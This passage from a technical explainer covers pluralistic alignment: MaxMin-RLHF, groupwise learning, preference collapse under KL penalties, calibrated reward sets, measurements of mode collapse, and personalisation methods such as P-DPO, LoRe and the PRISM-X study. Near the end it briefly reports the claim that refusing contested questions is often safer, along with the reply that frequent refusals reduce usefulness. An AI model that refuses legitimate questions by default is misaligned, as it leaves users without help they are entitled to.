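| Pair of groups | Single reward | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Second | 53.7% | 54.5% |
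| Third | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The worse-served group did better each time, but the test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A more serious objection is that the objective ignores group size. Suppose response A has a utility of 0.9 for 99% of users and 0.3 for the rest, while response B has a utility of 0.4 for everyone. MaxMin-RLHF trains the model to write B, which lowers utility by 0.5 for nearly everyone to raise it by 0.1 for 1% of users. The developer also decides how many groups to look for, and using more groups makes it more likely that a tiny group with unusual or harmful wishes determines the policy.

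It is also unclear which group is worst off. Adding 5 to every reward for one group leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but the algorithm may then never treat that group as the worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule combines the groups' rewards for each response and must give the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices, it has to be a weighted sum, such as an average. Developers can still use MaxMin-RLHF if they measure every group's reward from a common starting point, such as its average reward under the reference model, but the choice of starting point helps determine which group the rule protects.

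Another version of the idea minimises the largest DPO loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group with a smaller loss may still be far from the best it could have. A group whose members disagree will have a high loss under any policy, so training can keep concentrating on it even when other groups could gain more.

### Serving overlapping groups

Brodkey and colleagues propose groupwise learning from human feedback, which lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They aim for a policy that no fixed mixture of responses would beat on average among the members of any group.

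If groups didn't overlap, a developer could run Nash learning on each one. But a user may be a parent, a coffee expert and over 50, and can receive only one response. A separate policy for every combination of groups would solve this, but 20 groups have about a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

The algorithm instead keeps one mixture of responses for each group and gives each mixture a weight. When a user arrives, it forms a weighted average of the mixtures for that user's groups, and the user compares two responses. The winning response then becomes more likely in those groups' mixtures, and the weight of each of those groups rises if its mixture did better than the weighted average. The final policy averages the policies from every round.

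One comparison per user is enough. As data accumulate, every group's distortion, measured against its own best fixed mixture, falls to the limit for a whole population or below it. The error for a group shrinks roughly with

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{T\,p}}$$

where *m* is the number of possible responses, *T* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the group's share of users. A group with 1% of users therefore needs ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%, while adding more groups raises the requirement only slowly. The factor *m* − 1 applies when one response in each pair comes from the current policy. If the pairs are random, it becomes m(m − 1)/2, which for 1,000 responses is 499,500 instead of 999.

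For the coffee study described earlier, Brodkey and colleagues simulated choices from 3,369 people's ratings. There were six overlapping groups, consisting of everyone and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of people and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group:

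| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Serving coffees at random was better for the worst-served group than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those methods raised average utility but lowered utility for several groups. Random choice did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were false.

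These simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. With noisier choices (λ = 4), the coffee figures were similar, 1.09 for groupwise learning and 1.27 for Nash learning. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the coffee data, so other groups might benefit less.

The algorithm also stores a probability for every possible response to one prompt. That is practical for four coffees but not for everything a language model could write, and Brodkey and colleagues haven't trained a language model this way. The assistant also has to know which groups each user belongs to, and a minority within a group is protected only if the developer has listed it as a group too.

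### Learning more from each annotator

All these rules have less information to use when each annotator gives one anonymous choice. If the choices between two responses split evenly, everyone may be indifferent, or half the people may strongly prefer one response and half the other. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. At λ = 5, indifferent people would repeat their choice half the time, while people who value one response at 1 and the other at 0 would repeat it 99% of the time.

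Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how preferences are distributed in the population. Developers could then use rules that take equality into account, such as maximising the product of people's utilities. If one response gives everyone 0.6 and another gives half the people 0.9 and the rest 0.3, the averages are equal, but the first response has the higher product.

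DPO effectively treats the average of many people's choice probabilities as the choice probability of an average person. The error depends mainly on how much people's utilities differ. The partial correction by Shirali and colleagues estimates that difference using a second comparison by the same person, which need not involve the same pair as the first.

They also found an exact method for when someone from every group judges every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Suppose one person from each group in the earlier example compares A and B at λ = 5. The odds of choosing A are e^0.5 for the person from the larger group and e^−5 for the other. When the two agree, the odds that they agree on A are the product of these, e^−4.5. Dividing the exponent, −4.5, by λ gives −0.9, the sum of the two differences in utility, 0.1 and −1.

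The drawback is that the groups agree only 38% of the time, and full agreement becomes rarer with more groups. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can also use the pairs on which groups disagree and still be exact. To use all the data, developers have to train a reward model for each group and average them.

Response times could provide similar information without identifying anyone. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, *b* for one response or −*b* for the other. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a speed *v*, equal to the difference in utility. The resulting choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with λ = 2*b*, and the average time to decide is

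$$\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

In the example with A and B, choices alone put A first at λ = 50, but response times would also show how strongly people feel. With *b* = 25, members of the larger group, whose utilities differ by 0.1, take 247 units of time on average, and members of the smaller group, whose utilities differ by 1, take 25. Dividing *b* by these times gives about 0.1 and 1. The average difference is then 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34, so B correctly ranks first.

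Echenique and colleagues derive an exact version of this calculation that works with one choice per person, and show how to estimate *b* from the same data. They tested it on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Their method did as well as one given *b* in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased no matter how much data was used.

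The basic method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If boundaries differ, a careful person who takes longer would seem to have weak preferences. Reading time may be a bigger problem for language models, because the time an annotator spends on two long answers depends heavily on their length and difficulty. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody has tested the method on these datasets.

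### What each rule counts as fair

The earlier example with A and B shows how much the choice of rule matters. A gives 60% of users a utility of 0.6 and the rest 0, while B gives the same two groups 0.5 and 1. The table shows what each rule would do at λ = 50 with unlimited data and no KL penalty. It assumes that everyone's utilities are on a common scale for MaxMin-RLHF and that each user's group is known for groupwise learning.

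| Rule | What the policy writes | Larger group's utility | Smaller group's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted reward | A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Nash learning | A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average utility, estimated from response times | B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | A 45% of the time, B 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Groupwise learning | A for the larger group, B for the smaller | 0.60 | 1 | 0.76 |

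Nash learning treats a policy as fair if no alternative would win a majority against it, so it takes into account how many people prefer a policy but not how strongly. Maximising average utility treats a large gain for a few people as equal to small gains for many. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the utility of the worst-off group. In this example, the larger group is worst off under B, so MaxMin-RLHF chooses a policy that gives each of its members 0.05 more utility than under B and each member of the smaller group 0.45 less.

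Groupwise learning does best in this example because it doesn't have to choose between the groups, which is a good reason to use it for matters of taste, such as answer length. It helps less when everyone should get the same answer, as with a question of fact or a rule about dangerous requests. The developer then still has to choose among the other rules, and more data can't determine whether a strong preference should outweigh a majority.

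## Reproducing the spread of human opinion

Suppose a city's residents disagree about car-free streets. Half want many more, 30% want more with exemptions for some drivers, and 20% want to keep the current rules. If the KL penalty is weak, a model trained on one fitted reward will give almost everyone who asks the same answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use this question to illustrate three other aims, which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, had defined:

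| Aim | What the model does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the reasonable views (Overton pluralism) | Presents all three positions | Does the answer include every view that people support, and only those? |
| Following a stated perspective (steerable pluralism) | Told to put people with limited mobility first, argues consistently from that priority | Is the answer faithful to the perspective? |
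| Matching a population's shares (distributional pluralism) | Gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Are the model's frequencies close to people's? |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. A model that covers all the views gives everyone the same long answer, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest for advice. A model that matches the share of people holding each view gives each person a single view, chosen at random in proportion to those shares, which they suggest for uses such as simulating a survey.

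Each aim is easy to confuse with variety. A model could cover every view by listing all the views it can generate, so a test must also count the listed views that nobody holds. A model told to answer as an older resident may change its answer a lot and still produce only a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing its answers with those of actual older residents, and including questions that age groups answer the same way, where the model's answer shouldn't change.

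Only four of the 29 works that met the criteria for classification tested coverage, and none tested it separately for countries or social groups. One of the four, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), trains a single small model to present several views. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

### Why training exaggerates the majority

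A perfect reward model doesn't prevent training from narrowing the spread. Suppose 70% of people choose answer A over answer B, and the reward model predicts exactly that. The difference in reward is then log(0.7/0.3), and putting it into the KL-penalised optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The trained model's split between A and B therefore depends on β and on the reference model:

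| Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 70 to 30 | 84 to 16 | 99.98 to 0.02 |
| 10 to 90 | 21 to 79 | 38 to 62 | 99.8 to 0.2 |

A β below 1 exaggerates the majority's preference, and a reference model that favors one answer adds its own bias. In general, the optimum matches people's choices only when β is 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case, in which the minority's answer all but disappears, preference collapse. More comparisons can't prevent it, because the reward is already correct. Stopping training early leaves the model closer to where it started, but doesn't correct the optimum it is being trained toward.

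The reward itself can also favour common answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* found that annotators tend to choose text that a pretrained model considers more likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This is called typicality bias. Suppose it adds *a* log π_ref to the reward. For equally good answers, the optimum is then proportional to

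$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + a/\beta}$$

If the reference model splits 60 to 40 between two such answers and *a* is 0.5, people choose the more typical one only 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, the trained model writes it 92% of the time.

### A penalty that matches people's choices

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a function R that makes the optimum match the choices the reward model predicts. The policy maximises

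$$\sum_i \pi_i\big[r_i + R(\pi_i)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) must be the same for every response. Matching means that π_i equals exp(r_i)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward r_i is then log π_i + log Z, and substituting this gives

$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

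The left-hand side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants don't affect which policy scores highest, since they add the same total to every policy's score. The remaining term, −log π, gives rare responses a larger bonus. Its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. In the 70 to 30 example, with a reward of 0.85 for A and 0 for B, always writing A scores 0.85, an even split scores 1.12, and a 70 to 30 split scores 1.20, the maximum.

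With more than two responses, the method must also assume that choices follow an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, in which adding a paraphrase of one response lowers the share of the others. Suppose B has two wordings, and each loses to A by 70 to 30. The three responses get probabilities in the ratio 7 to 3 to 3, so A's share falls from 70% to 54% although nobody's opinion has changed.

Nonsense is a bigger problem, because the entropy bonus rewards any variety. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model this way, its text became unreadable. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. So they restricted the bonus to responses that the reference model gives a probability of at least α, and kept an ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

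To test this version, they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for the two responses with the reward model's prediction. The table shows the average divergence between these probabilities and the prediction, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column uses the best of three values of α.

| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
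| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

Xiao and colleagues report improvements of 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. The OPT figure comes from the runs at β = 0.1. Because β divides the reward in these experiments, this setting exaggerates a predicted split of 70 to 30 into a target of 99.98 to 0.02. At β = 1, where the target is the reward model's own prediction, the improvement for OPT was 24%.

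The divergence is also a doubtful measure of the spread of opinion. It compares the probabilities of two exact texts, which depend heavily on length. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a response ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely, whatever view it expresses. The matched models didn't produce more varied text either. At β = 1, the best Llama version had lower entropy than the standard one (0.79 against 1.05), and its responses were more than twice as long. The derivation is sound, but these experiments don't show that a language model trained this way expresses opinions in the right proportions.

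### Keeping several reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep a set of reward functions instead of changing the penalty. Each function has a weight and "votes" for the response it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of votes equals the share of people who prefer that response:

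$$\sum_j w_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] = p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Two reward functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are enough to reproduce the 70 to 30 split. Three equally weighted functions can reproduce the cycle among A, B and C from the previous section, which no single reward function can fit.

A developer then trains one policy on each function. Depending on which of the three aims it serves, the system can show all the policies' answers, pick the policy that fits a user's stated preference, or draw a policy at random according to the weights.

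Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with known shares. But an approximately calibrated set can be small, since the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can, without losing much accuracy, drop functions that disagree with people unusually often. Dropping them is useful because a set could match the overall shares and still include a function that represents extreme views.

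The method builds its set of functions one at a time. The first learns the share of annotators who chose each response, not just the majority's choice. Each later function learns from the errors that remain, and the program then readjusts all the weights. The method doesn't require the annotators' identities, but several annotators have to judge each pair.

They tested it with reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using four datasets. On pairs from new prompts, two to four functions matched the shares better than any single function that always votes for the majority's choice, and the gains tapered off at around six. That is a weak baseline, because on a 70 to 30 split a function that always votes for A has a squared error of 0.09, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% and have no error. The advantage of the set is that it yields several coherent policies,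 but the researchers only used the functions to rank sampled responses and didn't train the policies.

Pairwise shares also don't determine people's first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody's favourite is B. The pairs also split evenly if half rank B over A over C and the other half the reverse, but then nobody's favourite is A. A calibrated set could reproduce either population, so policies drawn from it might often give an answer that nobody would put first. Halpern and colleagues note that, to avoid this, developers would have to ask people to choose from larger sets of responses.

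### How much variety models have lost

Early evidence came from opinion surveys. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with people's before and after alignment training, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions of answers are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, compared with a distance of 0.26 between Americans' and Japanese people's answers. Nearly all the tested models' answers moved further from people's after alignment training. Some of these models, such as Alpaca, had only had supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the sole cause.

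*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of models' responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The study collected 50 responses to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models and compared them using text embeddings, which represent texts as vectors. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

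*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these figures exaggerate the effect. The original study used responses to unrelated requests for comparison, which have a similarity of about 0.1. But two responses to the same request that express different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the unrelated responses as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline.

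Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each response compared time to. Of 2,150 responses from models in the original study, 90% compared it to a river. That is very concentrated, but people have made the same comparison since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would make it if given the same prompt. The researchers tried to find out by asking crowdworkers, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

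A clearer test is to ask for something with a known distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and found that more than 94% of calls produced the same option. Raising the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, would not have fixed this. For some prompts, the top options' scores differed by more than 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

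Training doesn't always narrow the spread. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' answers vary more than the human data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variation.

Developers can also recover some variety without training. Verbalized sampling, which gave the 2025 paper its name, relies on models being better at describing distributions than at sampling from them. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program draws one joke according to those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among responses that could be classified, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The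 effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that may be due to chance. Among training methods, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* lists Spectrum Tuning, which trains on varied valid answers, and DivPO, which favours good but rare responses when selecting preference data.

Preference training also depends on whether the reward reflects disagreement. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models and language-model judges tracked the average rating less well when people disagreed. The models and judges also did worse on responses of similar quality, which is partly expected because there is less difference to detect.

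### A perfect average that is wrong for every group

A model can match a population's shares exactly and still misrepresent everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups choosing between A and B, and a model that answers on behalf of each:

| | People who choose A | Model's answers that choose A |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

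The usual measure is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Here it is 0 overall and 0.6 in each group. A model that chose A half the time in both groups would also match overall, with a distance of 0.3 in each group. The reversed model is therefore worse than one that treats the groups identically, but both get the same score when tested on the whole population. Pairwise calibration has the same limitation, since it doesn't use annotators' identities.

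The distance can also be small even when the model leaves out a view entirely. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

Testing each group separately exposes these errors, but only if each group has enough respondents. If 20 out of 25 people in a group choose A, the group's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Dividing people by age, sex and religion together quickly produces groups that small.

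### When a model should not match the shares

Matching the spread of opinion is wrong for questions with a correct answer. If 30% of people believe that antibiotics cure colds, a model that matches opinion will give that wrong answer to 30% of those who ask. Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only where there is no single correct answer and the response depends on opinion. Developers then need a way to recognise such questions, and people sometimes disagree about which questions qualify.

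Matching also repeats harmful views in proportion to their popularity. Sorensen and colleagues reply that a developer could first define a window of reasonable answers and match the shares only within it. In the car-free streets example, excluding an answer held by 20% of people would raise the other two from 50% and 30% to 62.5% and 37.5%. This avoids the worst cases, but whoever sets the window decides whose opinions count. Survey data can't settle that choice, or which population a general-purpose assistant should match. An assistant used in both Japan and the United States can't match both countries with one set of shares.

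Matching the spread of opinion can give fewer users the answer they want than always giving the most common answer, even when every answer is reasonable. Suppose 70% of users want A, 30% want B, and the model can't tell which user is which. Always writing A gives 70% of users what they want. If the model instead writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, only 58% get what they want (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because many users who want A get B. The case for matching is therefore stronger when the whole collection of answers matters, as in simulated surveys or a large batch of story ideas, than when each person asks once and acts on the reply.

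On highly contested issues, Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring public opinion, but they add that a neutral answer can hide a slant and that frequent refusals make an assistant less useful. Covering the main views avoids refusing, but it can make a fringe position look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. An assistant could tell everyone who asks about car-free streets that residents split roughly 50, 30 and 20 percent, and explain why. No answer would then depend on a random draw, though the figures would have to come from a real survey.

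## Adapting the model to each person

If 70% of users want one answer and 30% want another, a model that can't tell them apart can satisfy at most 70%, while one that knows what each user wants can satisfy everybody. Personalisation gives different people different policies, so it doesn't need premise 4, at least for choices that affect only the user. The difficulty is that a reward model usually takes thousands of comparisons to fit, and few people will make more than a dozen. The main methods deal with this in different ways:

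| Method | What it stores about a user | How it learns this | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile or memory in the prompt | A text | The user writes it, or a language model summarises past conversations | The model reads the text again with every request |
| Weights on several rewards | A few numbers | The user sets them | Developers choose the rewards and train the model to follow any weights |
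| Learned user vector | A vector that stands in for a few tokens | Training on the user's comparisons | Each new user's vector needs training |
| Mix of shared rewards | A few weights | Fitting them to the user's comparisons | The model often has to write several answers so that a program can pick one |

### Profiles and user-set weights

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes putting profiles and memories in the prompt as the dominant approach in deployed assistants. Users can read and correct a profile, and developers don't have to retrain the model. But a profile contains only what someone managed to put into words, and the model may use it badly.

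*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents directional preference alignment, in which users express their preferences as numbers instead of text. A reward model scores each answer for helpfulness and verbosity, and the user states a weight for each in the system prompt. Suppose a full answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and a concise one scores 70 and 40. With weights of 1 and 0, the full answer has the higher weighted total, 80 to 70. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the concise answer does, 32 to 22.

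Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow such weights. They drew five pairs of weights for each prompt and had the model write 16 answers for each pair. They then fine-tuned the model on the answer with the highest weighted score for each pair, with the weights included in the prompt. They did this for four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU-hours. The final model made better trade-offs between helpfulness and length than a DPO-trained model with the same starting point when scored by their own reward model, but was only competitive with it when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

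Users can adjust only the qualities that the developer chose to score, and they have to know what they want. Someone who dislikes an assistant's answers may not realise that verbosity is the reason.

### A learned vector for each user

A model can instead infer preferences from a person's choices. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each user a vector that takes the place of ten tokens at the start of the prompt. Training adjusts the vectors and the language model together. If *h* is the DPO margin defined earlier, $h_u$ is its value when the policy has user *u*'s vector, and $h_0$ is its value with a generic vector, the personalised DPO (P-DPO) loss is

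$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{P\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \sigma(\beta h_u) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma(\beta h_0)\big]$$

Each comparison therefore trains the model twice, as evidence about the person who made it and about people in general. The constant α, usually 0.5, sets the weight of each. For an unknown user, the model uses the generic vector, plus any profile the user has written, and behaves much like a model trained with ordinary DPO.

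A user's vector can be the generic vector plus a personal offset, or a weighted mix of a small set of shared vectors. The mix stores less per person and lets similar users share data. Both add few parameters compared with a separate model for each kind of user.

Li and colleagues tested the method on ten people's comparisons of Reddit summaries, which they relabelled so that seven people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. They count this as correct because an empty summary is the shortest possible, but hardly anyone who likes short summaries wants an empty one. IPO was designed to fix this problem, which arises when choices are unanimous, as they easily can be in a dataset as small as one person's.

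They also trained on PRISM, the dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people. GPT-4o, playing the PRISM participants, chose the P-DPO models' responses over those of a model trained with ordinary DPO 62 to 66% of the time. The test had only 76 samples from 20 people, and ties counted as wins for both sides. Ten of the 20 people weren't in the training data, so the models had no learned vector for them.

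### Mixing a few shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that everyone's reward is a mix of the same few rewards:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_j w_{u,j}\, R_j(x,y), \qquad w_{u,j} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{u,j} = 1$$

Training fits the shared rewards $R_j$ and the training users' weights together to comparisons labelled with who made them. Developers don't need to name the rewards in advance. For a new user, the program keeps the shared rewards fixed and finds the weights that make that person's choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

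Suppose there are two shared rewards, one that favours detail and one that favours brevity. A new user puts weight *w* on detail and 1 − *w* on brevity, and compares a fuller answer with a shorter one three times:

| Comparison | Fuller answer's lead on detail | Fuller answer's lead on brevity | User picks | Best-fitting *w* so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 | Shorter | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | Fuller | 0.375 |
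| 3 | 5 | −3 | Shorter | 0.27 |

In the first comparison, the fuller answer's reward is higher by 4*w* − 4(1 − *w*) = 8*w* − 4. The user picks the shorter answer, which suggests *w* is below 0.5, and with no other evidence the best fit is the extreme value of 0. In the second, the fuller answer's reward is higher by 8*w* − 2, and the user picks it, which suggests *w* is above 0.25. The third choice suggests *w* is below 0.375.

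People choose with some randomness, so these limits aren't strict. A weight of 0 or 0.5 would still make the three choices about a third as probable as the best-fitting weight does. A weight of 1 would make them about 2,700 times less probable. The three comparisons therefore rule out a user who cares only about detail, but leave a wide range of other weights possible.

The third comparison was useful because the weight fitted so far, 0.375, predicted that either response was equally likely to be preferred. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) uses a similar mix of rewards and a related principle for choosing comparisons. It picks the pair for which predictions from the still plausible weights differ most. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

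Bose and colleagues tested their method on PRISM, with fewer than four training examples per person on average. The method predicted 71.0% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for a single shared reward. For people whose data wasn't used to learn the shared rewards, the figures were 71.0% and 61.0%. The gain was smaller on Reddit summaries, where the method scored 66.5%, compared with 63.7%, with 150 examples per training user. These experiments measured how well the rewards predicted choices between existing answers, not whether people liked the answers a model wrote using those rewards.

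Shenfeld and colleagues tested written answers with 28 volunteers. Each first made 15 comparisons, which the program used to fit that person's weights, then compared 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. They preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57 to 77%). But volunteers didn't see answers written for somebody else or for the average user, so some of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone would have liked.

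### Why the training users have to differ

In the worked case, the two shared rewards were known. Suppose instead that a developer has to learn them from users who all weigh detail and brevity equally. The developer can learn only the sum of the two rewards from these users' choices. If an answer's fitted detail reward is 3 too high and its fitted brevity reward is 3 too low, the errors cancel for all these users, so more of their comparisons won't expose the mistake. For a new user with a weight of 0.9 on detail and 0.1 on brevity, the answer's reward will be too high by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4.

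Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a theorem. It requires the users' weights to cover every direction in which an error in the shared rewards could change somebody's best response. One way to guarantee this is for the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^{\top}\big]$$

to be invertible. With five shared rewards, that takes at least five users, none of whose weights is a combination of the others'. A thousand users who all want the same thing would not be enough.

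The theorem concerns regret, the reward users lose because the model recommends what it estimates to be best instead of what is best. Kang considers a simple learner that refits the rewards after every comparison and samples new responses from the resulting policy. If the diversity condition holds, this learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Kang proves that if the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has a worst-case regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

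Diversity may be less necessary than claimed, because the theorem covers a fixed set of users. An error that can't be detected from any of their choices doesn't change their own rewards, so it shouldn't change their best responses either, at least when each best response leads by a clear margin, as the theorem assumes. Kang's main result for stored comparisons also doesn't list diversity as an assumption. The stronger reason for recruiting varied users is that the shared rewards have to work for newcomers who weigh them differently, as in the example.

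### PRISM-X: asking the same people two years later

Evidence on whether personalisation improves results is mixed. Kang cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which methods without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones. Most tests of written answers have used simulated users. Kirk and colleagues instead invited back 530 of the people who had given their preferences for PRISM about two years earlier. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32.

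Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as its developer Meta released it.
- The prompted model had a profile of the participant in its prompt. Some participants got an 8-billion-parameter version and others a 70-billion-parameter one. The profile contained either demographic facts alone or also the participant's stated preferences and a summary that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data.
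- The pooled model was the 8-billion-parameter model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM comparisons.
- The personalised model was the same model after P-DPO, with a learned vector for each participant.

Participants held conversations on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had not covered the last of these. Participants first picked one of four responses to their opening message. After talking with all four models for at least two minutes, they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

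| Measure | Prompted | Generic | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first-response picks | 17.7% | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to generic | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rating, relative to generic | −3.6 | 0 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Weekly price, relative to generic | −$0.22 | 0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the other two on all these measures, but the personalised model was only slightly better than the pooled one. Its ratings were 1.5 points higher, so pooled training accounted for about three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings over the generic model. The difference between the personalised and pooled models was statistically significant for ratings, borderline for first picks and price, and not significant for final rankings.

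Prompting the model with a profile of the person did worse than using no personal information at all. The model with the learned vector, which took up 10 tokens, had an average rating of 65. The average rating was 52 with the demographic profile, which took up 175 tokens, and 59 with the fuller profile, which took up 581. Outdated profiles probably don't explain the lower ratings, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

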